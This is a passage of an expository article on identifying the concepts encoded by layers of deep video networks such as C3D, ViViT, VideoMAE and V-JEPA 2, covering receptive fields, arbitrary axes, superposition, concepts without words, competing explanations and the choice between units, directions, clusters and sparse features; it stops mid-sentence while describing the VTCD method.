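# Identifying the concepts learned by each layer of deep spatio-temporal networks

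## What a deep spatio-temporal network is and what it means to name a layer

A deep spatio-temporal network is a neural network that processes video through a sequence of layers, each of which turns one block of numbers into another. The first such networks mostly sorted short clips into actions or sports. Current ones also process visual input for robot planning and for language models that answer questions about video. Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs score well on some task, but it doesn't label the numbers that the layers produce along the way. Naming a layer means identifying, after training, which concepts its numbers encode. A concept is a property that people can state and check on a clip, such as "hand" or "moving left".

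### Layers, units and directions

A toy network with two filters is enough to define the terms. Its input is a grey-scale video in which 0 is black and 1 is white. Each filter covers a patch of three frames by three pixels by three pixels, so it has 27 weights, one for each position. It multiplies every pixel value in the patch by its weight and adds up the products. Filter A has the weight −1 throughout the first frame, 0 in the middle frame and +1 in the last, so its sum measures how much the patch has brightened. Filter B has −1 in the left column of every frame, 0 in the middle column and +1 in the right, so its sum measures how much brighter the right side is than the left.

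Sliding both filters over every position in the clip is a 3D convolution, and the results together form a layer. Each single result is an activation. All the results of one filter make up a channel, and in a convolutional network a channel counts as one unit. The receptive field of an activation is the part of the input that can change it, here a block of 3×3×3. (Real layers also pass each sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The toy leaves this out.)

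We can compare a white object sliding into or out of a black patch, one column per frame, with two cases in which nothing slides.

| Event in the patch | A | B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object enters from the right | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Object enters from the left | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| Object leaves to the right | −6 | 6 | 0 |
| Whole patch turns from black to white | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Still edge, white on the right | 0 | 9 | 9 |

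Unit A outputs 6 when an object enters from either side, and unit B outputs 6 when an object enters or exits on the right. Only their sum identifies an object entering from the right, because it reaches its maximum of 12 only for that event. The sum is an example of a direction, which is a weighted combination of a layer's units written as a vector. Here the vector is (1, 1), and unit A alone is the special case (1, 0).

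"Moving left" is only a partly fair name for the direction (1, 1), since a still edge scores 9 on it. This is a limitation of using two units and hand-picked weights. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, and most of them take their input from other units.

### How much of the clip one activation depends on

Video needs filters that move through time as well as space. Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* that a 2D convolution over a stack of frames returns a single image, so the time axis disappears after the first layer, whereas a 3D convolution returns another volume. Their network, C3D, has eight convolution layers with 3×3×3 filters. Pooling layers between them keep only the largest value in each small block. When they varied how many frames a filter spans in a smaller network, three frames worked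 best, and one frame did clearly worse than any other setting.

Stacking such layers widens the receptive field. Along any one axis, an activation in the third layer depends on three neighbouring activations in the second. Each of those depends on three in the first, but their ranges overlap, so together they depend on five. Those five depend on seven pixels or, along the time axis, seven frames. Every further layer adds two positions, so *n* layers reach 2*n* + 1 positions along each axis, and three layers reach a 7×7×7 region of 343 positions.

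A single 7×7×7 filter would need 343 weights for each pair of input and output channels, while three 3×3×3 filters need 81. In *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition*, Tran, Wang and colleagues (2017) explain that several small filters approximate a large one and add nonlinear steps between them. Their network, R(2+1)D, splits each 3D filter into a spatial filter followed by a temporal one, so each step widens the input region in either space or time, but not both.

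Pooling speeds up this growth. For C3D, which takes 16 frames of 112×112 pixels, the same sum with pooling included gives a reach of 14 frames and 26×26 pixels at the fourth convolution layer. At the fifth, the reach in time is 24 frames, longer than the clip. The idea that higher layers should cover more space and time also shaped earlier hierarchies such as DeSTIN. The C3D figures are upper bounds, though. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how strongly each input pixel affects an activation in ResNets, a common family of convolutional image networks, and found highly local regions that grew only gradually with depth.

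A video transformer has no such gradual widening built in. Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *ViViT*, cut the clip into non-overlapping tubelets, small blocks that extend over a few frames, and multiply each block by a learned matrix. The resulting vector is a token. After adding a code for each token's position, the network updates all tokens in every layer in two steps:

$$y = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z' = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(y)) + y$$

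Here *z* holds the tokens that enter the layer and *z′* the tokens that leave it. LN rescales each vector. MSA, multi-head self-attention, mixes the tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value from each token, compares each token's query with the keys of all tokens, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. Each token then receives the weighted average of the values. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The MLP, a small two-step network, processes each token separately. A unit in a transformer is one coordinate of the token vector or one neuron inside the MLP.

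In the plain design, the average runs over all tokens, so each token can draw on the whole clip from the first layer. Comparing all pairs of tokens takes a lot of computation, so Arnab and colleagues also built variants that need less. In one of them, a first stack of layers mixes only tokens from the same time step, and a second stack then mixes across time. No activation in the first stack can represent an event longer than a single tubelet.

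Researchers have measured how much of this freedom trained networks use. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer (ViT) for still images, measured "attention distance", the average distance over which a head gathers information. In the lowest layers, some heads already covered most of the image while others stayed local. Raghu and colleagues found the same mixture, but only after training on a very large image set. With less data, the low layers didn't learn to work locally, and accuracy was lower. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) reports unusually local heads alongside long-range ones about a third of the way through V-JEPA 2, a large video transformer from Meta. Depth is therefore a poor guide to how much of the clip a transformer's activation reflects.

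The "+ *z*" and "+ *y*" terms in the formula also matter for naming layers. A layer adds to the vectors it receives, so much of what it holds may come from earlier layers. For example, a "hand" concept found at layer 12 may have been computed at layer 4. Raghu and colleagues compared how different layers respond to the same images and found that transformer layers were far more alike than ResNet layers. When they trained models without these additive connections in one block, the layers before that block no longer resembled those after it.

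### What VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2 learn to predict

Much of the recent work on what video networks represent studies two encoders, which are networks that turn a clip into tokens for other systems to use. Neither uses human labels in its main training.

*VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) cuts a clip into blocks of two frames by 16×16 pixels, hides 90 to 95 per cent of them and trains the network to restore the missing pixels. The loss is the squared difference between the true and restored values. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the network could fill in missing pixels by copying them from neighbouring frames. To prevent this, VideoMAE hides the same patches in every frame. On Something-Something V2, a benchmark of 174 motion-centred actions, a network trained with this masking reached 69.6 per cent accuracy after further training with labels, compared with 61.5 per cent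 when whole frames were hidden. *VideoMAE V2* (2023) scales the method to a billion parameters and, to save computation, masks the decoder, which restores the pixels, as well as the encoder.

V-JEPA 2 also fills gaps, but its target is a set of learned vectors. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, minimise

$$\lVert P(\Delta_y, E(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(\bar{E}(y)) \rVert_1$$

where *y* is the full clip, *x* is the clip with patches missing and *E* is the encoder. *Ē* is a copy of the encoder whose weights follow the original's slowly. The predictor *P* receives the encoded visible patches and a marker Δ for each missing position, and must produce the vectors that *Ē* computes there. The symbol sg means that the error adjusts only the prediction, never the target. The point of predicting vectors is to let the network skip details that nobody could foresee, such as the exact place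 of every leaf on a tree. VideoMAE's loss rewards such details. Two networks of similar size, fed similar videos, may therefore need quite different names for their layers.

V-JEPA 2 applies its loss only to the encoder's final output, and the layers below learn whatever representations help reduce it. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) also applies the objective at several intermediate layers and includes the visible patches in the loss. Names established for the middle layers of V-JEPA 2 may therefore not fit those of V-JEPA 2.1.

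A single layer of ViT-L, the smallest V-JEPA 2 encoder, produces about 8.4 million activations for a clip of 64 frames at 256×256 pixels. Each tubelet spans two frames, so the clip has 32 time steps, each with 16×16 = 256 patches. That makes 32×256 = 8,192 tokens, and each token is a vector of 1,024 numbers.

| V-JEPA 2 encoder | Numbers per token | Layers | Activations per layer | Activations in all layers |
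|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 1,024 | 24 | 8.4 million | 201 million |
| ViT-H | 1,280 | 32 | 10.5 million | 336 million |
| ViT-g | 1,408 | 40 | 11.5 million | 461 million |

Most of these numbers don't need separate names, because the same weights process every token. Coordinate 300 of layer 12, for example, is the same unit in all 8,192 tokens. ViT-L therefore has 24 × 1,024 = 24,576 units, few enough for a patient team to inspect. But each layer also has infinitely many directions, since any weighting of its 1,024 coordinates is a direction.

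### From edges to objects

The best-known account of vision networks is that early layers detect edges, later ones textures, then parts, then whole objects. It comes largely from Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. To see what a channel responds to, they found its nine strongest activations across a set of images. For each one, they set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations backwards to the pixels, which left only the image structure that had caused the response. Layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, layer 3 to textures such as mesh patterns, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to entire objects such as keyboards.

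The method could correct a hasty name. The nine photographs behind one layer 5 channel seemed to have little in common until the projection showed that the channel responded to grass in the background. Still, a person had to choose the name from the pictures. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey, calls this subjectivity a major limitation of visualisation in general. The published pictures also came from a random subset of channels.

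This account leaves much unresolved for video, starting with motion, which photographs do not contain. Early layers could detect "moving left", since the toy filters above pick up something like it from 27 pixels. Detecting it could also require tracking an object, which would place it in later layers. Tran, Wang and colleagues considered both possibilities and built some networks with temporal filters only in the early layers and others with temporal filters only in the late ones. The networks with early temporal filters matched full 3D networks in accuracy. This result shows where temporal filters suffice, but not what the layers represent, and in V-JEPA 2 the direction of motion becomes readable only about a third of the way up the network.

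A video network's accuracy may also depend little on motion. When Tran, Wang and colleagues wrote, an image network that processed single frames came remarkably close to the best result on Sports-1M, a collection of over a million sports videos. A single channel can also respond to both appearance and motion, in which case neither "edge" nor "object" describes it. Tran, Bourdev and colleagues applied the projection method of Zeiler and Fergus to C3D and reported channels that follow appearance in the first few frames and the salient motion after that.

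The other gaps concern why layers progress from edges to objects. In a convolutional network, small receptive fields keep the low layers from detecting whole objects, but a plain video transformer has no such limit. Zeiler and Fergus also trained their network to name objects, so object-like channels near its output are unsurprising. VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2 are trained without object labels. The edges-to-objects account may hold in part for these models, but this still has to be shown layer by layer.

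### Four meanings of "what has this layer learned?"

People who ask what a layer has learned may want to know any of four things, and a name that is right for one may be wrong for another.

Researchers may want to know what makes a unit respond. The evidence is then a set of inputs, such as the nine images that activate a channel most strongly, and the name summarizes what those inputs share.

Researchers may instead ask what can be decoded from the layer. They train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a chosen concept from the layer's activations. In the toy network, a probe could learn the weights (1, 1) and detect objects entering from the right, though no single unit responds to that event alone. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not whether any later layer extracts it.

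Establishing what the network uses is harder, because it takes an intervention. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across their test images and recorded both the activations and the classifier's output. For a photograph of a car whose correct label was "car wheel", the strongest channel in layer 5 responded to the text on the bodywork, yet the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. Naming the channel "text" correctly describes what drives it but does little to explain how the network recognises a car wheel. Joseph and colleagues found a similar problem in V-JEPA 2, a video network. They could read the direction of motion from its middle layers, but when they pushed the activations along a single probe direction, the decoded angle stayed more than 80 degrees from the target. Pushing along all the probe directions they had found brought the error below half a degree. Because they still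 measured the effect with a probe, the experiment is better evidence of how the layer stores direction than of how the network uses it.

The remaining question is how much of the layer a set of names accounts for, and it gets the least attention. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, Tjitrahardja (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each token's vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, to the tokens of V-JEPA 2's ViT-L encoder. With 32 of 16,384 entries active per token, the sums reproduced 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. Tjitrahardja then inspected the ten entries whose activity rose most around the moment when an object in the clip began to change, looking at five clips for each. Tjitrahardja tentatively described five of these entries, for example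 as a hand shifting its hold on a nearby object, but the other five stayed ambiguous. Ten more entries, whose activity fell around that moment, shared only a loose pattern of ongoing activity without abrupt change. More than 16,000 entries therefore remain unnamed, and the dictionary does not reproduce the other 29 per cent of the variance.

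## Why activations are hard to name

Looking at more clips might not have clarified the dictionary entries that Tjitrahardja found ambiguous. A unit's strongest clips may look equally puzzling whether the unit mixes several concepts or responds to a single concept that has no name. Telling these causes apart matters because they need different remedies.

### Axes that need not mean anything

A layer's units are the axes along which the network stores its numbers. Between two linear steps, those axes are arbitrary. Suppose one step computes *W*₁*x* and the next multiplies the result by *W*₂. Put a rotation *R* after the first step and undo it in the second:

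$$(W_2R^{-1})(R\,W_1)\,x = W_2W_1x$$

The output stays the same for every input, yet each unit in between now holds a different mixture of the old ones.

The toy network with filters A and B has no nonlinear function, so it has this freedom. Rotating its axes by 45 degrees gives two new units, A′ = (A + B)/√2 and B′ = (B − A)/√2.

| Event in the patch | A | B | A′ | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object enters from the right | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 0 |
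| Object enters from the left | 6 | −6 | 0 | −8.5 |
| Object leaves to the right | −6 | 6 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Whole patch turns from black to white | 9 | 0 | 6.4 | −6.4 |
| Still edge, white on the right | 0 | 9 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

A later unit that used to add A and B can multiply A′ by √2 instead and still get 12. A′ peaks for an object entering from the right, which no single unit did in the first version. The two networks behave identically, so their behaviour gives no reason to prefer one set of names. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such axes a non-privileged basis and points out that any invertible matrix would work in place of the rotation.

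Applying a nonlinear function to each unit separately removes most of this freedom. The usual function is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. When an object enters from the left, the original units hold (6, −6), which ReLU turns into (6, 0). The rotated units hold (0, −8.5), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), so no later matrix can recover the event.

Two kinds of change do survive ReLU: reordering the units and multiplying a unit by a positive number *c*. The second works because ReLU(*cz*) = *c* ReLU(*z*), so the next layer can divide by *c* (*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, 2026). *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) proves that these are the only linear changes that ReLU allows. *Relative Representations* (2024) extends much the same restriction to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU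 that many transformers use. Rescaling still matters a little for naming, because a unit that peaks at 40 need not be more important than one that peaks at 2.

Godfrey and colleagues also checked the result on a small convolutional network that classifies photographs. They transformed one layer just before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Random reordering and rescaling reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation did.

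This shows that ReLU makes the axes special, but not that concepts align with them. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tested that on small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. Bird designed activation functions whose special directions did not coincide with the unit axes. In the main example, Bird swept a cone of about 26 degrees from one special direction to the next and counted the activation vectors inside it. After training, but not before, the vectors clustered around the special directions or their opposites, not around the unit axes. The experiment left out normalisation and other influences that might favour particular axes, so it isolates the effect of the activation function. It is not yet known how strong this effect is in a large video model.

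In video networks, there is more reason to name the channels of a ReLU convolution than the coordinates of a transformer's tokens. Attention and the MLP both add their results to the token vector, and no ReLU acts on that vector as it passes from layer to layer. Elhage and colleagues therefore classify the token vector as non-privileged and the neurons inside the MLP as privileged. The 24,576 units of V-JEPA 2's ViT-L encoder counted earlier are token coordinates, and little in the architecture gives any one coordinate a meaning of its own.

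If random directions in a layer are as easy to name as its units, the units are arbitrary axes. Godfrey and colleagues found this equal ease of naming in image networks that had no activation function at the layer they examined. Names may also fail to carry over between training runs. They joined the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another that had started from different random weights. With only reordering and rescaling at the join, the hybrid usually lost less than about 10 per cent accuracy. An unrestricted linear map did clearly better, so the second network's units were not just reordered and rescaled copies of the first's.

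### More features than dimensions

Even where the axes are special, many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed how superposition arises in networks small enough to analyse completely.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Call them "hand", "moving left" and "grass", and give them directions 120 degrees apart:

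$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The dot product between any two feature directions is −0.5. The layer stores a clip as the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature back, the next layer takes the dot product of that sum with the feature's direction and applies ReLU.

| Present in the clip | Stored activation | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
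|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Hand, moving left | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered exactly, because ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. When two features occur together, each is recovered at half strength, and when three occur together, they cancel out.

Whether superposition reduces error depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability *p*, always at strength 1. The superposed layer then has an expected squared error of 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. A layer that instead gives two features an axis each and drops the third, always guessing its average value *p*, has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). Superposition has the lower error whenever *p* is below one third. At *p* = 0.05 its error is about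 a twelfth of the alternative's, because a feature that is present is usually present alone.

Elhage and colleagues let networks find such arrangements by training. Their model compresses a list of features with a matrix *W*, expands it again with the transpose of *W*, adds a bias *b* and applies ReLU. When a single feature is present at full strength, the loss is

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\right)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

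where *W*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *I*ᵢ is its importance. The first sum penalises features that the network fails to reproduce. The second penalises interference, false readings of features that are absent. With zero bias, a negative overlap adds nothing to the second sum. In a purely linear network an overlap of −0.5 costs as much as one of +0.5, and storing more features than dimensions never pays.

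One such model had to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a regular pentagon overlap by +0.31, so ReLU alone no longer removes the interference, and the model learned negative biases that subtract the small false readings.

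The pentagon also produces polysemantic units. If its first feature lies along the first axis, the second unit responds with 0.95 to one feature and 0.59 to another, though the two may be unrelated. The unit therefore has no single correct name, even though the layer as a whole distinguishes the features.

A token of 1,024 numbers has far more room for features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In a related toy model with 1,000 features, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that frequent features were better represented and that most feature vectors had a length close to one or zero. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, changed the degree of superposition. Two video networks with the same architecture might therefore treat a rare concept quite differently. All of this evidence comes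 from small models with synthetic features, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of it carries over to real networks.

Superposition is the likely cause when a unit's strongest inputs fall into unrelated groups and another direction in the layer picks out only one of those groups. Whether inputs are unrelated is a judgement, though. The nine photographs that puzzled Zeiler and Fergus turned out to all contain grass. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs. The inputs that activate a unit are then a concept by definition, and whether the unit is polysemantic depends on human vocabulary. In their example, a unit responds to all tigers and also to cars. Someone searching for a tiger detector will find it, but someone who tries to name the unit from its inputs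 won't call it "tiger".

### Concepts without words

Training adjusts a middle layer to compute quantities that later layers can use to reduce the loss, whether or not people have words for them. Unit A of the toy network is a mild case, since a clause is enough to describe what it measures ("how much a patch has brightened over three frames"). Describing a quantity built from hundreds of such measurements might take a page.

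Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this gap is general. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and expect differences even where a familiar word seems to fit. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", an activation in an OpenAI network that correlated reasonably well with the sentiment of a text. They would write its name as "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, so that readers don't assume it matches the human concept. They propose new words for machine concepts that have no close human match.

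Hewitt and colleagues grant that a longer description in existing words may exist for any concept, but consider it too cumbersome to use, as if people had to spell out what a house is each time they mentioned one. This is a large concession for someone naming layers, because a long description can still be checked on clips. They also argue that machines with superhuman skills will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts, contrary to the view that larger models will come to share human concepts.

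A later experiment suggests how odd the mismatch can be. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes training a new word for the language model Gemma that produced single-sentence answers when used in a prompt. Gemma's list of synonyms for the new word included "lack". The paper calls "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that causally affects the model but that people wouldn't have guessed. This was an informal test on one model, and a video encoder can't be asked for synonyms.

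Stronger evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned the game by playing against itself and surpassed all human players. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracted concepts from its activations without naming them first. For a given position they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with inferior sequences from its own search. They then looked for a sparse vector *v*, one with few entries that matter, such that

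$$v^{\top}z_t^{+}\;\geq\;v^{\top}z_t^{-}$$

at every step *t*. Here *z*⁺ is the layer's activation along the preferred sequence and *z*⁻ its activation along an inferior one. These concepts belong to a plan that unfolds over several moves, much as a temporal feature belongs to several frames.

The researchers next tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished one, trained it on example positions for the concept and tested it on other positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also required that a combination of patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduce the concept's vector better than one from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

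Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked on puzzles that illustrated the surviving concepts, without ever seeing labels for those concepts. They first solved a set unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
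| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

"Solved" means that the player found AlphaZero's move. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study, with four players and about four puzzles per concept in each phase, is a proof of concept. They also mention that the solutions may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero moves, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from this priming.

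The researchers' difficulty in naming their own concepts is as informative as the scores. They describe one concept as "roughly" manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies. Yet a player can apparently learn to apply such a concept from examples. When a word is missing, people can sort new cases correctly after seeing enough old ones, but nobody can write down a rule that sorts them as well.

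In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between AlphaZero's representations and human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. The share of familiar concepts may vary with layer depth. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers and 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. Video networks may not show the same pattern, but this result is a reason not to expect their last layers to be the easiest to name.

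### Several explanations for the same evidence

Two different names for the same unit can both pass every test. Suppose a network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on, and two of its units each output the number of inputs that are on. If we count the first unit as active when it outputs at least 1, and the second only when it outputs 2, then the first computes OR, the second computes AND, and the network computes "OR but not AND". Swapping the two thresholds swaps the names, and the new account fits every input just as well.

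In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations of a trained network that computed XOR perfectly. The network had two hidden layers of three units each. They found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. There were on average 535.8 consistent ways to interpret a circuit's units as logic gates, which gives about 45,500 explanations in all.

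They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for units that could implement their intermediate steps. Units matched a step only if changing their activations affected the network's output in the same way that changing the step affected the algorithm's output. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and between them they could be placed in the network in 159 different ways. So even this causal test, which is stricter than checking what a unit responds to, didn't produce a single answer.

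When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation, and choosing the simplest didn't narrow them to one either. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This gives some hope for video networks, since they have to encode many things in the same units.

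It is debatable whether these results apply to video, because they come from tiny networks with Boolean tasks, and nobody can enumerate every explanation of a large model. Méloux and colleagues did, however, find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. If two names for a unit lead to the same predictions and the same successful interventions, a user may not care which is right. The difference starts to matter on new clips. A unit that responds to moving hands may detect hands or motion, and nobody can tell which from clips in which every hand moves. There is reason to doubt a name when a rival name fits all the existing results but predicts a different outcome for a test that nobody has run.

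### Features that fire away from their evidence

A researcher can look at the pixels around a certain spot to see why a convolutional channel fired there. In a plain video transformer, the surrounding pixels may not explain the activation, because attention can bring in values from anywhere in the clip.

Attention can make a feature appear where its concept is absent. Suppose "hand" has its own direction, and a token over a hand has a value of 10 along it, while a token over a blank wall 20 time steps away has a value of 0. If the wall token attends to the hand token with a weight of 0.6 and the head passes the direction on unchanged, the wall token leaves the layer with a value of 6. A researcher who plots the feature over the clip will see it active on the wall and may conclude that it means "wall" or "background". The plain design also lets tokens draw on later frames, so a feature for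 a closing door could fire before the door begins to close.

Attention weights alone do not show where the evidence came from, because a token receives each value multiplied by its weight. A weight of 0.1 on a value of 50 contributes 5, whereas a weight of 0.9 on a value of 1 contributes 0.9. After a few layers, the information may also have passed through several intermediate tokens.

A token's location in a transformer is still some evidence of what its activation represents, because each token keeps its own content and some attention heads attend mainly to nearby tokens. But V-JEPA 2's training may encourage tokens to include information from other parts of the clip, because its target vectors come from an encoder that processes the full clip.

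Hiding parts of the input is a direct way to check which parts an activation depends on. If covering the patch where a feature fires barely changes the activation, but covering a distant patch makes it collapse, the evidence is in the distant patch and the feature's name should come from there.

### Why some activations can still be named

None of these obstacles makes a layer unreadable, and there are good reasons to expect some order in it. The main one is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that each feature corresponds to a direction. A layer's activation is then a sum,

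$$h = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$$

where *x*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* and *W*ᵢ is its direction. Elhage and colleagues argue that this format suits neural networks because a unit in the next layer can pick out a feature with a single dot product. A feature stored in some curved arrangement would take more than one step to retrieve. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen".

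If the hypothesis holds, searching over directions instead of units may still find the features that arbitrary axes and superposition hide. Schut and colleagues relied on this assumption in the AlphaZero study and found vectors that they could teach to another network, though they note that they may have missed concepts with a nonlinear form. A direction alone doesn't define a concept, however. Zhang and colleagues point out that interpreters name a direction from the examples that activate it most, and that which examples count as active depends on a threshold as well as on the direction. Even when the direction is right, there may be no word for the concept, or more than one explanation may fit.

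Some single units match concepts without any search. Elhage and colleagues cite the curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image network, and report that such units seem rare in large language models. Bird also found a few in small autoencoders. The difficulty of naming a layer's activations therefore varies with the architecture, the layer and the concept. V-JEPA 2, for example, spreads the direction of motion over many dimensions.

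## Choosing what to name: neurons, directions, clusters and sparse features

Before naming what a layer has learned, researchers must choose what to attach the names to. The four main candidates are neurons, directions, clusters and sparse features. Neurons are already part of the network, while directions must be found, usually with labelled examples of a concept. Clusters are groups of similar activations, and sparse features are the entries of a dictionary that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns.

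The earlier toy layer with three features in two dimensions shows how neurons, directions, clusters and sparse features differ. It stores "hand" as (1, 0), "moving left" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "grass" as (−0.5, −0.87), so a token over a hand that moves left holds (0.5, 0.87). The second unit has the value 0.87 for this token and −0.87 for grass, so it mixes two concepts. The token's dot product with the "moving left" direction is 0.5, whereas a hand or grass alone gives −0.5, so a threshold of 0.25 detects the movement. Clustering with one centre per concept can't assign the token to a single cluster, because it lies at a distance of exactly 1 from both "hand" and "moving left". A sparse dictionary can correctly describe the token as one "hand" plus one "moving left".

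In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) write several of these options as versions of a single problem:

$$\min_{Z,\,D}\ \lVert A-ZD^{\top}\rVert^2$$

Each row of *A* is one activation vector, each column of *D* is a direction, and each row of *Z* lists how much of each direction that activation contains. The methods place different constraints on *D* and *Z*. k-means clustering allows one direction per activation, with a weight of one. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, allows any weights but requires perpendicular directions, so it can't return more directions than the layer has dimensions. An SAE allows many overlapping directions but only a few non-zero weights per activation. Each constraint reflects an assumption about how the network stores concepts, and PCA's assumption is a poor one if superposition is common in video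 networks.

### Units and directions

Units are a practical choice because they need no fitting and are the same for everyone who downloads the network. But some have no sensible name, and a researcher can't tell in advance which ones.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a study in which Zimmermann and colleagues showed people the images that activated a unit most and least, then asked which of two new images would also activate it strongly. They tested 80 units in each of nine image models and concluded that more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret. A later automated version of the test found that the differences between models came mainly from a tail of highly uninterpretable units, which it linked to superposition. A few interpretable units are therefore poor evidence about the rest of a layer. People can also choose the right image by elimination, without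 knowing what the unit responds to. The task would probably be harder with video clips, since two clips can share an object, a movement or both.

Directions suit a concept that a researcher already has in mind. Given clips with and without hands, the researcher can fit the direction that best separates their activations. The main drawback is that the researcher names the concept before searching, so this method finds only concepts that someone thought to label.

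A concept may also need more than one direction, as with the angle in which an object moves. If a layer stored this angle along a single line, 0 and 359 degrees would be at opposite ends, although the two movements look almost the same. A linear code for the full circle needs at least two directions, and V-JEPA 2 appears to use many more. The name then applies to a subspace, the set of all linear combinations of those directions.

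### Clustering regions of video

Clustering doesn't need a list of concepts. Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) introduced Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD), the first concept-discovery method for video transformers, in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*. They wanted to avoid naming single neurons because one neuron can't capture a representation spread over many.

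VTCD examines each attention head separately. It runs the network on 30 videos and collects the keys that the head computes. SLIC, a form of k-means that keeps every group compact and connected, then divides each video's keys into about 12 tubelets. The tubelets take their shape from the activations, unlike the fixed blocks that a video transformer turns into tokens. Earlier methods for still images segmented the pixels instead, but a video has far more possible segments, and segments chosen by colour may not match anything the layer encodes. VTCD averages the keys within each tubelet to get one vector per tubelet, or about 360 per head.

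The next step groups tubelets from different videos. Kowal and colleagues use convex non-negative matrix factorisation:

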